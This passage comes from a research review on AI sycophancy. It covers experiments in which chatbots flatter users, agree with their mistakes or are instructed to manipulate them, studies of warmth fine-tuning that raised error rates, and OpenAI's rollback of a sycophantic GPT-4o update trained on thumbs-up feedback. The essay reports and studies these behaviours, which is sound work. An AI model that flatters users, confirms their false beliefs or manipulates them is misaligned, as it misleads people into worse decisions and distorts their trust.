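The experiment can't test the ingratiation hypothesis, because it compared an AI with people rather than a flattering AI with a plain one. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, and the human advisers wrote 65. The AI also gave more facts and explained its reasoning more often. Any of these differences could have raised its rating. The measure of trustworthiness also combined honesty with competence and loyalty.

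### A small effect across thirty decisions

A much larger experiment did find that sycophancy changes decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 Americans each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, what a cure for a disease is worth, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Many of these have no correct answer. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either without advice or after talking to one of two versions of a chatbot. Both ran on OpenAI models, but the researchers told one to help people feel confident in their initial leaning.

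Even the ordinary version was sycophantic. About 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, without advice, people who had leaned in opposite directions made decisions 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic one narrowed it by 0.03, which was not significantly different from zero.

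The ordinary chatbot brought the two groups closer together, although 82 per cent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected conversations with it to push them further apart. It probably had this effect because it still gave people some information and some arguments against their leaning. The more sycophantic version gave them less information and fewer such arguments.

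The difference between the two chatbots was highly statistically significant, but it amounted to about a tenth of a standard deviation in the average person's decision. The Harborview and lottery experiments would probably both have failed to detect an effect of that size. It would have changed the share of people switching in Harborview by about 5 percentage points, where the margin of error was 11, and donations in the lottery experiment by a little over £2, where the margin of error on the difference between AI and human advice was more than £5.

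Arguments that supported a participant's leaning probably influenced decisions more than flattery did. Conlon and Schwardmann had another AI model rate each conversation for flattery, for agreement, and for the share of arguments that supported the participant's leaning. The share of supporting arguments best predicted how far people's decisions converged, and flattery predicted it least well. These are correlations, and the three kinds of sycophancy tend to occur together. But the results match Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts change attitudes more than validation does.

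Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that last difference was only borderline significant. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a chatbot that agreed with them, but the comparison was with one that condemned them. People may like an assistant that takes their side but see no benefit in one that does so even more strongly.

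Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask how honest either chatbot seemed, but their explanation of the results involves perceived integrity. They propose that people who use AI regularly expect it to lean towards their own view and so discount its support. On this account, these users doubt the assistant's candour but still learn from what it tells them, much as the ingratiation hypothesis describes. Consistent with this explanation, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly (p = 0.02), although frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

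If people can discount sycophancy once they expect it, warning them about it should reduce its influence, though warning labels may be less effective than this implies.

 

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw the AI, but not its effect on how right they felt in a personal conflict or how willing they were to repair the relationship, the same outcomes that Cheng and colleagues used. Smith and colleagues' labels worked better, but they told people what the chatbot was trying to achieve. People can know that an assistant tends to agree with everyone without knowing which of its arguments to ignore or what it has left out.

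## Tasks where agreement or warmth brings errors

When a task has a right answer, researchers can tell whether people make mistakes by following an agreeable assistant, whether they notice the mistakes, and whether those who notice stop relying on the assistant.

### Students debugging code

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), 24 undergraduates repaired two machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. The students knew the basics of the subject but were not experts. One program predicted which people had high incomes, and the other predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each. In the income program, for example, one income group outnumbered the other ten to one in the data, and the code did not correct for this.

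Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a correcting one for the other, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before each reply, another AI model with the solutions listed any misconceptions in the student's message. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to go along with these. The other chatbot had no such instruction and usually corrected them. The experiment therefore varied agreement and not praise, and in the published example even the correcting chatbot starts with "Great idea".

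The researchers measured performance with the F1-score, which is high only when a program finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. Students closed 49 per cent of the gap between the scores of the faulty program and the fully repaired one with the correcting chatbot, but only 5 per cent with the sycophantic one. The difference has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the sycophantic chatbot clearly did harm, though how much is uncertain.

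To measure reliance, two researchers divided each session into episodes in which the student pursued a single goal. They counted an episode as over-reliance if the student asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it and the student acted on the reply. Students spent 47.4 per cent of their time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot and 3 per cent over-relying on the correcting one. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because a chatbot that seldom confirms misconceptions can seldom cause over-reliance, but the F1-scores don't have this problem.

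Students acted on the two chatbots' advice about equally often overall, so there is no sign that they relied less on the sycophantic one. But the experiment had only 24 students and could have missed a moderate difference.

After both sessions, the researchers asked the students to compare the chatbots. Half noticed no difference, and another five mentioned something else, such as formatting or tone. Only seven described a difference related to sycophancy. In a larger group, the share who noticed could be from about 15 to 49 per cent. Sycophancy should be harder for ordinary users to notice because they seldom have a second chatbot to compare, but they also have more than 15 minutes to notice it.

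Ratings of the chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. Yet students thought their program had improved more with the correcting chatbot, so they had some sense of how each session had gone. Several blamed themselves when a session went badly. One said of chatbots in general that "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt", but blamed a poor result with the sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions.

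Noticing the sycophancy did not necessarily protect students either. One student said the sycophantic chatbot "just said my thoughts are right" but had still over-relied on it, though the student may have realized it was just agreeing only during the interview. Another student rejected the correcting chatbot's accurate diagnosis and then rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

Bo and colleagues did not ask students how honest the chatbots seemed, so the experiment can't show whether perceived integrity fell. It may also exaggerate the harm from everyday sycophancy, because the researchers encouraged students to state their theories about the code. They did this because the two chatbots behaved much alike when people asked open questions.

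### A chatbot that people could stop using

In an earlier experiment, people did rely less on a chatbot that agreed with them. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used the standard ChatGPT of the time, and half used a version built to agree with whatever they said. Participants gave an answer, consulted the chatbot and then gave a final answer. They had to consult it on the first question but could skip it on the other two.

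Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version. Stated trust rose in the standard group and fell in the agreeing group.

However, following a chatbot that always agrees with you means keeping your own answer, so some of those 29 people may have ignored everything it told them. The useful part of Carro's measure is whether people chose to ask the chatbot again.

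The groups may not have been fully comparable either. Carro rejected another 70 people, some for not following instructions and some because the chatbot had given them accurate answers instead of agreeing, which could only happen in the agreeing group.

Half of each group saw the correct answer after each question. Among users of the agreeing chatbot, stated trust fell significantly for those who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not for those who didn't (p = 0.26). This suggests people minded the errors more than the agreement. But each half had 25 people, so the difference between the two drops was probably not significant.

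Of the 25 who never saw the answers, 16 used the agreeing chatbot throughout. Fifteen of them said its responses were not reliable or accurate, and 12 gave its tendency to agree with them as the reason. They kept using an assistant they thought was telling them what they wanted to hear, which seems to fit the ingratiation hypothesis only in part. Under that hypothesis, people keep relying on a flatterer because they still think it competent, but these people did not think the chatbot competent, and they risked nothing by asking it.

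### Why the students kept going

The sycophancy of Carro's chatbot was easy to notice. Carro called its agreement "highly exaggerated", and a chatbot that only repeats your guess about Napoleon has clearly added nothing. The students' sycophantic chatbot, by contrast, gave them new code and explanations, which looked like help. One student spent several exchanges trying to get irrelevant code to run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

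Checking was easier in the quiz too, at least for those who saw the correct answers. The students could run their program, but they couldn't tell from a low score which piece of advice was wrong, or whether they had applied good advice badly. The organiser of the village fair would have the same difficulty if an assistant agreed with her figure of 100 lunches. If she ran out by noon, she might attribute the shortage to the fine weather instead of her estimate.

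The quiz participants also lost nothing by giving up on the chatbot. They had already written down an answer, and skipping the chatbot saved time. The students, by contrast, had a few minutes to solve a problem that most of them could not have solved alone. No experiment has varied visibility, checking and ease of leaving separately, so it is unclear how much each matters.

Agreement doesn't always make people's work worse. Naveed and Fain also had 198 people draft two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from a chatbot. Another AI model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between the accuracy-first, ordinary and sycophantic versions of the chatbot. Most people can write a complaint without help, so poor feedback does little damage. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026)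 makes the related point that, in education, feedback that echoes students' own answers puts those who know least at a disadvantage.

### Training models to sound warmer

In these experiments, researchers deliberately made the chatbots agree with mistakes. A company could also introduce errors by accident when it only wants its assistant to sound friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They fine-tuned five models, which means they trained finished models further on examples of the replies they should give.

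The examples came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. Warmth meant empathy, informal language, words like "we", and validation of the user, so it overlapped with ingratiating style but was not mainly praise. The researchers trained GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, and models from Mistral and Qwen on these examples. People who compared replies from the original and retrained models rated the retrained models' replies as warmer.

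The warm models made more errors on all four tests. On average, error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives larger increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions.

The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as a mention of feeling sad or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals on the same questions.

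| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief, so extra agreement accounts for only about 4 points of the 11-point increase when the user expressed a false belief. The models would probably have made the other errors even if the user had not stated a false belief.

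Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers then trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the fine-tuning itself, caused the extra errors.

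### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that training on conversations unlike the test questions can itself make a model worse at the test, so isolating the effect of warmth requires a neutral comparison that uses the same conversations in no particular style. They trained three small models on two versions of a set of ChatGPT conversations, one with the original replies and one with the replies rewritten to be warm.

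In both teams' published figures, scores on the trivia, misconception and medical tests they shared fell by an average of 6.3 points after neutral training and 5.9 points after warm training. On this evidence, warmth did not add to the loss.

Both teams' results could be right. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which fine-tuning seems to harm more. Their neutral replies also came from early versions of ChatGPT, so the models may have learned to imitate a weaker assistant. These differences don't explain why cold training did so little harm to the larger models in the *Nature* paper. The fairest test would be to train large models on neutral, cold and warm replies of equal quality.

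Shi and colleagues also tried warm training on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. The average loss on the same three tests fell to about half a point. But the warm models' scores on a test of honesty fell by 23, 13 and 9 points, each with a margin of error of about 12 points. This test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. If this result holds up, warm training can leave a model able to answer correctly but less likely to do so when someone wants a different answer. The evidence is mixed, however, because the warm models in the experiment with ChatGPT conversations scored higher on honesty than the neutral ones.

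Telling a model to be warm has even less predictable effects than training it to be warm. Shi and colleagues told two models to be warm in every reply. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia fell from 73 to 62 per cent. A small Llama model's score on mathematics rose from 39 to 65 per cent, but its score on medical reasoning halved.

### Warmth as a cue to accuracy

Psychologists use the term "cue validity" for how well a cue predicts the trait it suggests. If warmth training raises error rates, a warm manner is some evidence that an assistant is less accurate. People tend to take it as evidence of the opposite. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, for instance, warmer replies made a chatbot seem slightly more competent.

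Even on the figures in the *Nature* paper, though, warmth is a weak cue. Suppose that half of all answers come from warm models, that the original models are wrong 20 per cent of the time and that the warm ones are wrong 27.4 per cent of the time. The correlation between a warm manner and a wrong answer is then

$$\frac{0.274-0.20}{2\sqrt{0.237\times0.763}}\approx0.09$$

A user who learns that an assistant is warm should lower their confidence in its answer only from about 76 to 73 per cent. The choice of model and the difficulty of the question matter far more, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across the tests. Warmth is a somewhat better cue when users have stated a false belief, but users don't know which of their beliefs are false.

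An assistant's resistance to pressure may matter more than its warmth, but people don't seem to put more trust in assistants that resist pressure better. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly challenge each version of their chatbot on factual questions. The accuracy-first version still got 81.9 per cent right, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic. Yet the people who discussed policy with these chatbots trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one. They never saw the factual test, so they weren't ignoring its results.

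Cue validity also determines whether people are right to suspect an ingratiating assistant. Three students in the debugging experiment said they treat an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning of unreliable answers. If warmer assistants make more errors, these students are right to be wary, and the mistake would be to follow such an assistant despite their doubts. Otherwise, their suspicion would lead them to distrust a friendly assistant even when it is accurate. Tone would not have helped the students in the experiment, because both chatbots were pleasant.

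There are good reasons to think warmth and errors need not go together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the link from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind, or from human raters who prefer kind answers to correct ones. They do not claim that every way of making a model warm has the same effect. A company could train an assistant on examples of kind but candid disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though Ibrahim and colleagues consider it an open question whether this would work.

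*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement or praise. An AI judge scored sycophancy in one set of conversations and, in another, whether the model responded properly to what the user had shared about their feelings and circumstances. Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26.2 per cent of conversations and failed to respond properly in 26.4 per cent, usually because it was cold. GPT-6 Astra was about as sycophantic, at 27.4 per cent, but failed to respond properly in only 0.9 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64.4 per cent. A user who chose Grok, the coldest of these models, in the belief that it would be the most candid would have got much less sycophancy than from Gemini, but only slightly less than from GPT-6 Astra.

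Ninety-four per cent of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a user who tests an assistant with a single question will miss most of them.

Pulipaka and colleagues changed the models' instructions rather than retraining them, so their results don't directly replicate the *Nature* paper. Telling Gemini to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy to 7.4 per cent, but the share of conversations in which it was cold or dismissive rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth made both models much less sycophantic without making them less kind. Sycophancy fell to 24.9 per cent for Gemini and 8.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with almost no coldness in either. The researchers tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

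## Designing assistants for calibrated trust

Even an assistant that never flattered anyone would sometimes be wrong, so its users would still have to judge when to follow it. Pilots and factory operators faced the same problem with automated controls long before chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed the research on those systems and advised designers to aim for appropriate rather than greater trust.

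Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and leads people to misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When trust falls short of the system's abilities, which is called distrust, people reject useful help, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers.

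Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific, meaning it should depend on the function and the situation. For example, someone might trust an assistant to scale up a recipe but not to predict how many people will come to a fair.

### Why less trust is not better trust

Suppose an assistant answers equal numbers of questions on two topics. It is right 80 per cent of the time on topic A and 55 per cent on topic B. A user working alone is right 65 per cent of the time on each topic.

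| When the user follows the assistant | Share of questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 65% |
| At random | 50% | 66.25% |
| At random | 70% | 66.75% |
| Always | 100% | 67.5% |
| Only on topic A | 50% | 72.5% |

If she follows the assistant on a share $r_A$ of the questions about topic A and a share $r_B$ of those about topic B, her overall percentage of correct answers is

$$65+7.5\,r_A-5\,r_B$$

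A general warning that cut her reliance from 70 to 50 per cent on both topics would leave her half a percentage point worse off, because she would reject good advice on A along with bad advice on B. But if she followed the assistant on the right half of the questions, she would do more than 6 points better than if she chose half at random. A researcher who found only that her trust had fallen could not tell which had happened.

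Lower trust helps when an assistant is worse than its user overall. If this assistant were right only 40 per cent of the time on topic B, its user would do better to ignore it than to always follow it, but she would still do best to follow it only on topic A.

To calibrate her trust, a user has to find out where the assistant is weak, and many people never check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a 2025 study of how people react to false answers from chatbots, cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

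Undue agreement makes an assistant's reliability even harder to judge, because people reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Suppose that the questions on topic A have two possible answers, and that the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the user's. Both are right 52 per cent of the time and both are wrong 7 per cent of the time, so when they agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.80\times0.65}{0.80\times0.65+0.20\times0.35}\approx88\%$$

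If a user is right 65 per cent of the time on her own and the assistant always agrees with her, their shared answer is also right 65 per cent of the time. If she doesn't realise this, she will be far too confident in that answer, even though she correctly judges how much the assistant knows.

### The problem with removing only the praise

Compliments are easier to find and remove than undue agreement, so a company might start with them. That could backfire, because Sun and Wang's results suggest that praise may make people more suspicious of agreement. If so, an assistant that stopped praising users but kept agreeing with them unduly would become more convincing.

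There is little evidence for this danger. The Decoder reported that in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal disputes, the chatbot's agreement still influenced people when its tone was neutral, but the neutral tone did not make the agreement much more persuasive.

Designers still have good reason to remove unearned praise. Calling the fair organiser gifted without having seen her work is slightly dishonest, whether or not it affects her decisions. If the assistant praises everything, she can't use its praise to tell her good plans from her bad ones. Praise is also a poor warning of inaccuracy, because an accurate assistant may pay compliments too. Yazan and colleagues found signs that praise can make an assistant's arguments less persuasive, which would be a disadvantage if the arguments were sound.

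The case for reducing agreement first is stronger because agreement changes the answer itself. Conlon and Schwardmann found that one-sided arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. The students who debugged code with an agreeing chatbot did much worse than those who used the other chatbot, even though both were pleasant. If undue agreement is fixed first, removing the assistant's compliments later can't hide it. A company that can do both at once has no reason to wait, but it should measure agreement again after any change of tone, because Ibrahim and colleagues' work on warmth training suggests that changing an assistant's style can also change its answers.

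### What happens when an assistant states its uncertainty

Companies can also give users better information about when to trust an assistant. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, but few have measured whether people then make better decisions.

| Measure | Ratings | Reliance or influence | Accuracy of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing confidence scores | Trust better calibrated | Depends on the format | No improvement |
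| Labelling sponsored products | People noticed more bias | No significant fall | Not measured |
| Explaining a change of view | No direct test | No direct test | No direct test |
| Disclaimer about data sources | No significant fall in trustworthiness | Not measured | Not measured |
| Warning about sycophancy | Small fall | No significant fall | Not measured |
| Warning about persuasion | No significant fall in trust in AI | Fell by about half | Not measured |
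| Marking manipulative wording and hidden aims | Large fall | Fell by 78% | Not measured |
| Training in how to avoid sycophancy | Not reported | Not reported | No significant gain |

An assistant that says how sure it is can calibrate people's trust without making their decisions more accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores had this effect. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

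The two-topic example suggests another reason good calibration may not improve decisions. Knowing the assistant's accuracy helped the user because she was better than it on one topic and worse on the other. If it were right 90 per cent of the time on A and 70 per cent on B, she should follow it on both, so accurate confidence scores would not change whether she followed it. She might still use them to decide which answers to check.

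In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with an AI's help. How finely the AI broke down its uncertainty affected how much they relied on it and how they checked its answers.

Companies may be reluctant to make assistants sound less certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) points out that people prefer more certain answers, and that developers train models on those preferences. People could therefore approve less of an assistant that admits doubt, just as they could of one that disagrees with them.

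### Explaining a change of view

Suppose the organiser objects to the figure of 140 lunches and the assistant lowers it to 110. It could say, "You know your event best," or it could say, "You've now told me that the school is bringing packed lunches for 90 children, so I've taken them out of the total." The second reply gives her a reason she can check, and it shows that the assistant changed the figure because of new information rather than because she objected.

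Lee and See similarly recommended that automated controls show operators intermediate results in a form they can understand. In their account, information about how a machine works serves the same purpose as evidence of integrity between people. By that standard, the assistant's arithmetic is a better guide than its tone to whether it deserves trust.

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether explaining a change of view protects people from sycophancy, and it may not. Kim and colleagues, cited in the same 2026 paper on false trust, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Another study cited there found that people trusted answers just as much when the explanation did not reflect how the model had reached them, at least when they saw each answer on its own. A sycophantic assistant could therefore give in to the user, invent a plausible reason, and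 keep the user's trust.

Kim and colleagues had better results with sources and visible inconsistencies, which reduced reliance on wrong answers. An assistant that changes a figure it gave earlier could state the old and new figures together and say which fact led to the change. If no fact did, the inconsistency would at least be easier to see.

### Disclaimers and warnings

General disclaimers seem to have little effect on trust. In an October 2023 experiment in Germany, 508 people read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered ratings of objectivity, but the drop was smaller than the minimum the researchers had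 decided beforehand to treat as meaningful.

More than half of the participants failed a check on what they had been told about the data sources, but excluding them did not change the result. All the answers in the experiment were correct, so a large fall in trust would not have been an improvement. A good disclaimer should make people warier of wrong answers than of right ones, which this experiment could not test.

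*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested more specific warnings. Its 2,610 participants discussed real personal conflicts with a chatbot that took their side. One group saw no label. A second group saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI, and this made no detectable difference. The third group's banner added that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also said that this could harm relationships and well-being. The table gives the effects of those last two banners in standard deviations, compared with no label.

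| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The title makes the contrast between perception and influence sound sharper than it was. Performance trust and people's belief that they were right fell by almost the same amount, though only the fall in performance trust was statistically significant. The margin of error is about 0.11, so the warnings could have reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, so the study did not rule out a useful effect. Still, none of the banners had a large effect on any measure.

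A brief warning worked better in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, a chatbot tried to change people's political opinions. Some participants first read that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warnings reduced the chatbot's influence by about 48 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 60 per cent). The absolute effect was modest, about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

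In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue. The added detail did not significantly improve on the general warning, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

The direction of the arguments may explain why this warning had a clearer effect than the sycophancy banners. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against people's existing opinions, unless those opinions were near the middle of the scale, so the warning gave people a reason to keep their opinions. A warning about sycophancy has to make people doubt a view that they already hold and have just heard someone support. That is probably much harder than persuading them that an opponent is biased.

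Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly, dropping by less than a point out of 100. That is encouraging, but it does not show that people became better at recognising bad arguments. All of the chatbots were trying to persuade, and the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides. A person who had read the warning might resist a sound argument as much as a misleading one.

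Warnings may not be enough to protect even perfectly rational users from false beliefs. In 2026, the trade news site PPC Land reported on a simulation by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which agreeable chatbots led perfectly rational users to become confident in false beliefs. Neither warning the users nor restricting the chatbots to facts completely solved the problem. True statements can still mislead, as they did in Batista and Griffiths's number game.

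### Marking manipulative wording

A label is more useful if it points to the passage that people should doubt. Smith and colleagues designed their interface, DISARM, to do this. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that it might be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that put emotional, cognitive or social pressure on the user. Users could click to see the suspect phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

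DISARM greatly reduced the chatbot's influence on people's beliefs, but the experiment tested all its parts together, so we can't tell whether the tags or the disclosure of hidden aims caused most of the reduction. Salvi and colleagues' "Sponsored" labels, which revealed a commercial interest without marking any wording, had no significant effect on which books people chose. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including how harmful the hidden aim was.

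The main practical obstacle is that Smith and colleagues' tags came from the manipulative chatbot itself. The chatbot had instructions to plan each tactic before writing a reply, and the interface read the plan. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would not disclose its chatbot's plans.

The researchers also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies and scored only 0.35 to 0.49, while an AI classifier scored 0.01 to 0.11 against their labels. An independent tool of this kind would miss a lot of manipulation and wrongly flag honest assistants.

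It is also unclear whether DISARM improves calibration, since everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot. After the researchers revealed the chatbot's aim, people in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell more among those who had used DISARM. Some of that caution may be justified, but it would also reduce trust in an honest assistant.

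### Teaching people to ask differently

Training can change users' behavior as well as their beliefs. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, 60 people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness for surviving various emergencies, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then made a final choice. They did two of these tasks before training and two after. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence.

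The specific training made GPT-4o less likely to copy a person's mistakes exactly. The odds that it would put a wrong item in the same position as the person had were about three quarters lower than in the group that got general tips. But it still included people's wrong items somewhere in its recommendations about as often as before, and people's final rankings were not significantly more accurate.

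With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile gain. The apparent success is also uncertain. The specially trained group started with more copying on a related measure, which was how closely GPT-4o's ordering of wrong items matched the user's, so some of the improvement may have been regression to the mean.

Still, it makes sense for users to leave their own estimates out of a question. If the organiser asks, "How many lunches should I plan for, with 420 visitors?", the assistant has no figure to agree with. The organiser loses nothing by leaving out an estimate she has no good reason for, but she should include real evidence, such as last year's sales, even if it influences the assistant.

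### The GPT-4o rollback

Users are limited in how well they can calibrate their trust if the company rewards its assistant for pleasing them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

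OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable trial.

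A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer before they know how it turned out. The organiser might approve of a reply that endorses her 100 lunches and discover the shortage only on the day of the fair. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement about the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, but satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy. Some of the students who debugged code with a sycophantic chatbot blamed themselves when the work went badly, so a satisfaction survey might have missed the harm.

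OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy as part of its release process and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if trial users liked the model. The second promise matters more, because some of OpenAI's testers had already sensed that something was wrong.

### What developers publish about honesty

When OpenAI released the update, its public *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A February 2025 version said that the assistant should not simply say yes to everything and could politely push back when a request ran counter to the user's interests. The rollback shows that a rule against flattery is not enough if the training rewards flattery.

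Publishing rules makes it possible to check whether models follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests for this at OpenAI, whose *Model Spec* covers honesty and personality as well as safety.

In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Under the constitution, a deliberately vague answer meant to placate someone is a breach of honesty. Anthropic also asks Claude not to be sycophantic or encourage reliance that isn't in the person's interest.

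Anthropic studied conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, using an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations overall, but in 38 per cent of those about spirituality and, according to an extract quoted by Willison (2026), 25 per cent of those about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

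These figures depend on the classifier's judgement, and a single rate doesn't distinguish the problem of praise from that of agreement. A company deciding which to fix first would need a separate rate for each. Still, praise in proportion to merit is a useful standard because it allows an assistant to say that something is good when it is.

### Why people may want warmth

People can have good reasons to want a warm assistant. Someone who has just lost a job may need to feel understood before they can think about the next application, and a nervous beginner may give up if every reply starts with a list of faults. Kindness can also help people accept unwelcome advice. Researchers and companies would overlook these reasons if they treated any preference for a friendly tone as a bias to correct.

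People also differ in what they want from an assistant. OpenAI said after the rollback that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users, and that it would let people choose among several. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists users' freedom to customise the assistant among its general principles.

This argument supports letting users choose an assistant's manner much more than letting them choose undue agreement. Users can see what they are getting when they pick a friendly tone, but if they pick an assistant that agrees with them, they can't see which facts it leaves out and so can't easily judge what they are losing. Some people may knowingly want only encouragement, for example before a performance, when it is too late to change anything. They are not relying on the assistant for an assessment, and it doesn't deceive them if it encourages them without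 pretending to give one.

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy in which Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are testing whether some sycophancy is acceptable, and for whom. They distinguish numerical sycophancy, which moves an answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which consists of flattery, reassurance and tone. These correspond closely to undue agreement and ingratiating style.

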